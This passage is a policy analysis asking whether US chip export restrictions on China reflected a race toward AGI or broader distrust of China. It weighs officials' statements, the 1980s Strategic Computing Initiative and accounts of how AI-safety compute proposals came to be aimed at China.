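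The sales are less inconsistent if officials were competing for the world market, as Krishnan described. But the claim that there was a single race policy would still require evidence that officials considered China's progress toward AGI when they chose which chips to sell. The limits on H200 sales are some evidence that they did, though the government's share of the revenue suggests that money also mattered.

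There is also the possibility that officials who distrusted China would have adopted the same measures without thinking about AGI. When the podcast's host asked Sullivan why Americans should fear China in particular, he gave four examples:

- Subsidized exports could destroy American factory jobs.
- In 2019 China had put pressure on the National Basketball Association after a team's manager commented on Hong Kong.
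- It had planted malware in American infrastructure.
- It was building up its armed forces.

None of these depends on AGI.

The United States had also tried to beat a foreign rival in AI long before ChatGPT. According to the AI Now Institute, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s on a Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed. It did so partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. Since Japan was an ally, fear of falling behind in technology was apparently enough to motivate the program.

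If distrust of China alone explains the chip restrictions, the government should have treated other important technologies the same way. To some extent it did, since it also restricted investment in Chinese quantum technology and hypersonic systems. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Matheny had asked how many other technologies offered an opportunity like chips. The team eventually did something similar with biology equipment, but Buchanan thought chips and AI offered by far the most leverage. That could be because AI was especially important or because so few companies make the best chips. A good test would be a technology with equally few suppliers, clear military uses and no connection to AI. If the government restricted it just as strictly, belief in powerful AI would look unnecessary to explain the chip restrictions.

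An article in The Cairo Review gives a different account of how the two concerns merged. According to the article, people worried about AI safety first proposed limits on computing power to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI, and the focus shifted to China in 2021 and 2022. Those dates are somewhat late, because CSET's papers were already about China in 2020. But if the order is right, AI safety researchers supplied much of the case for controlling computing power, and distrust of China determined whom the government used those controls against.
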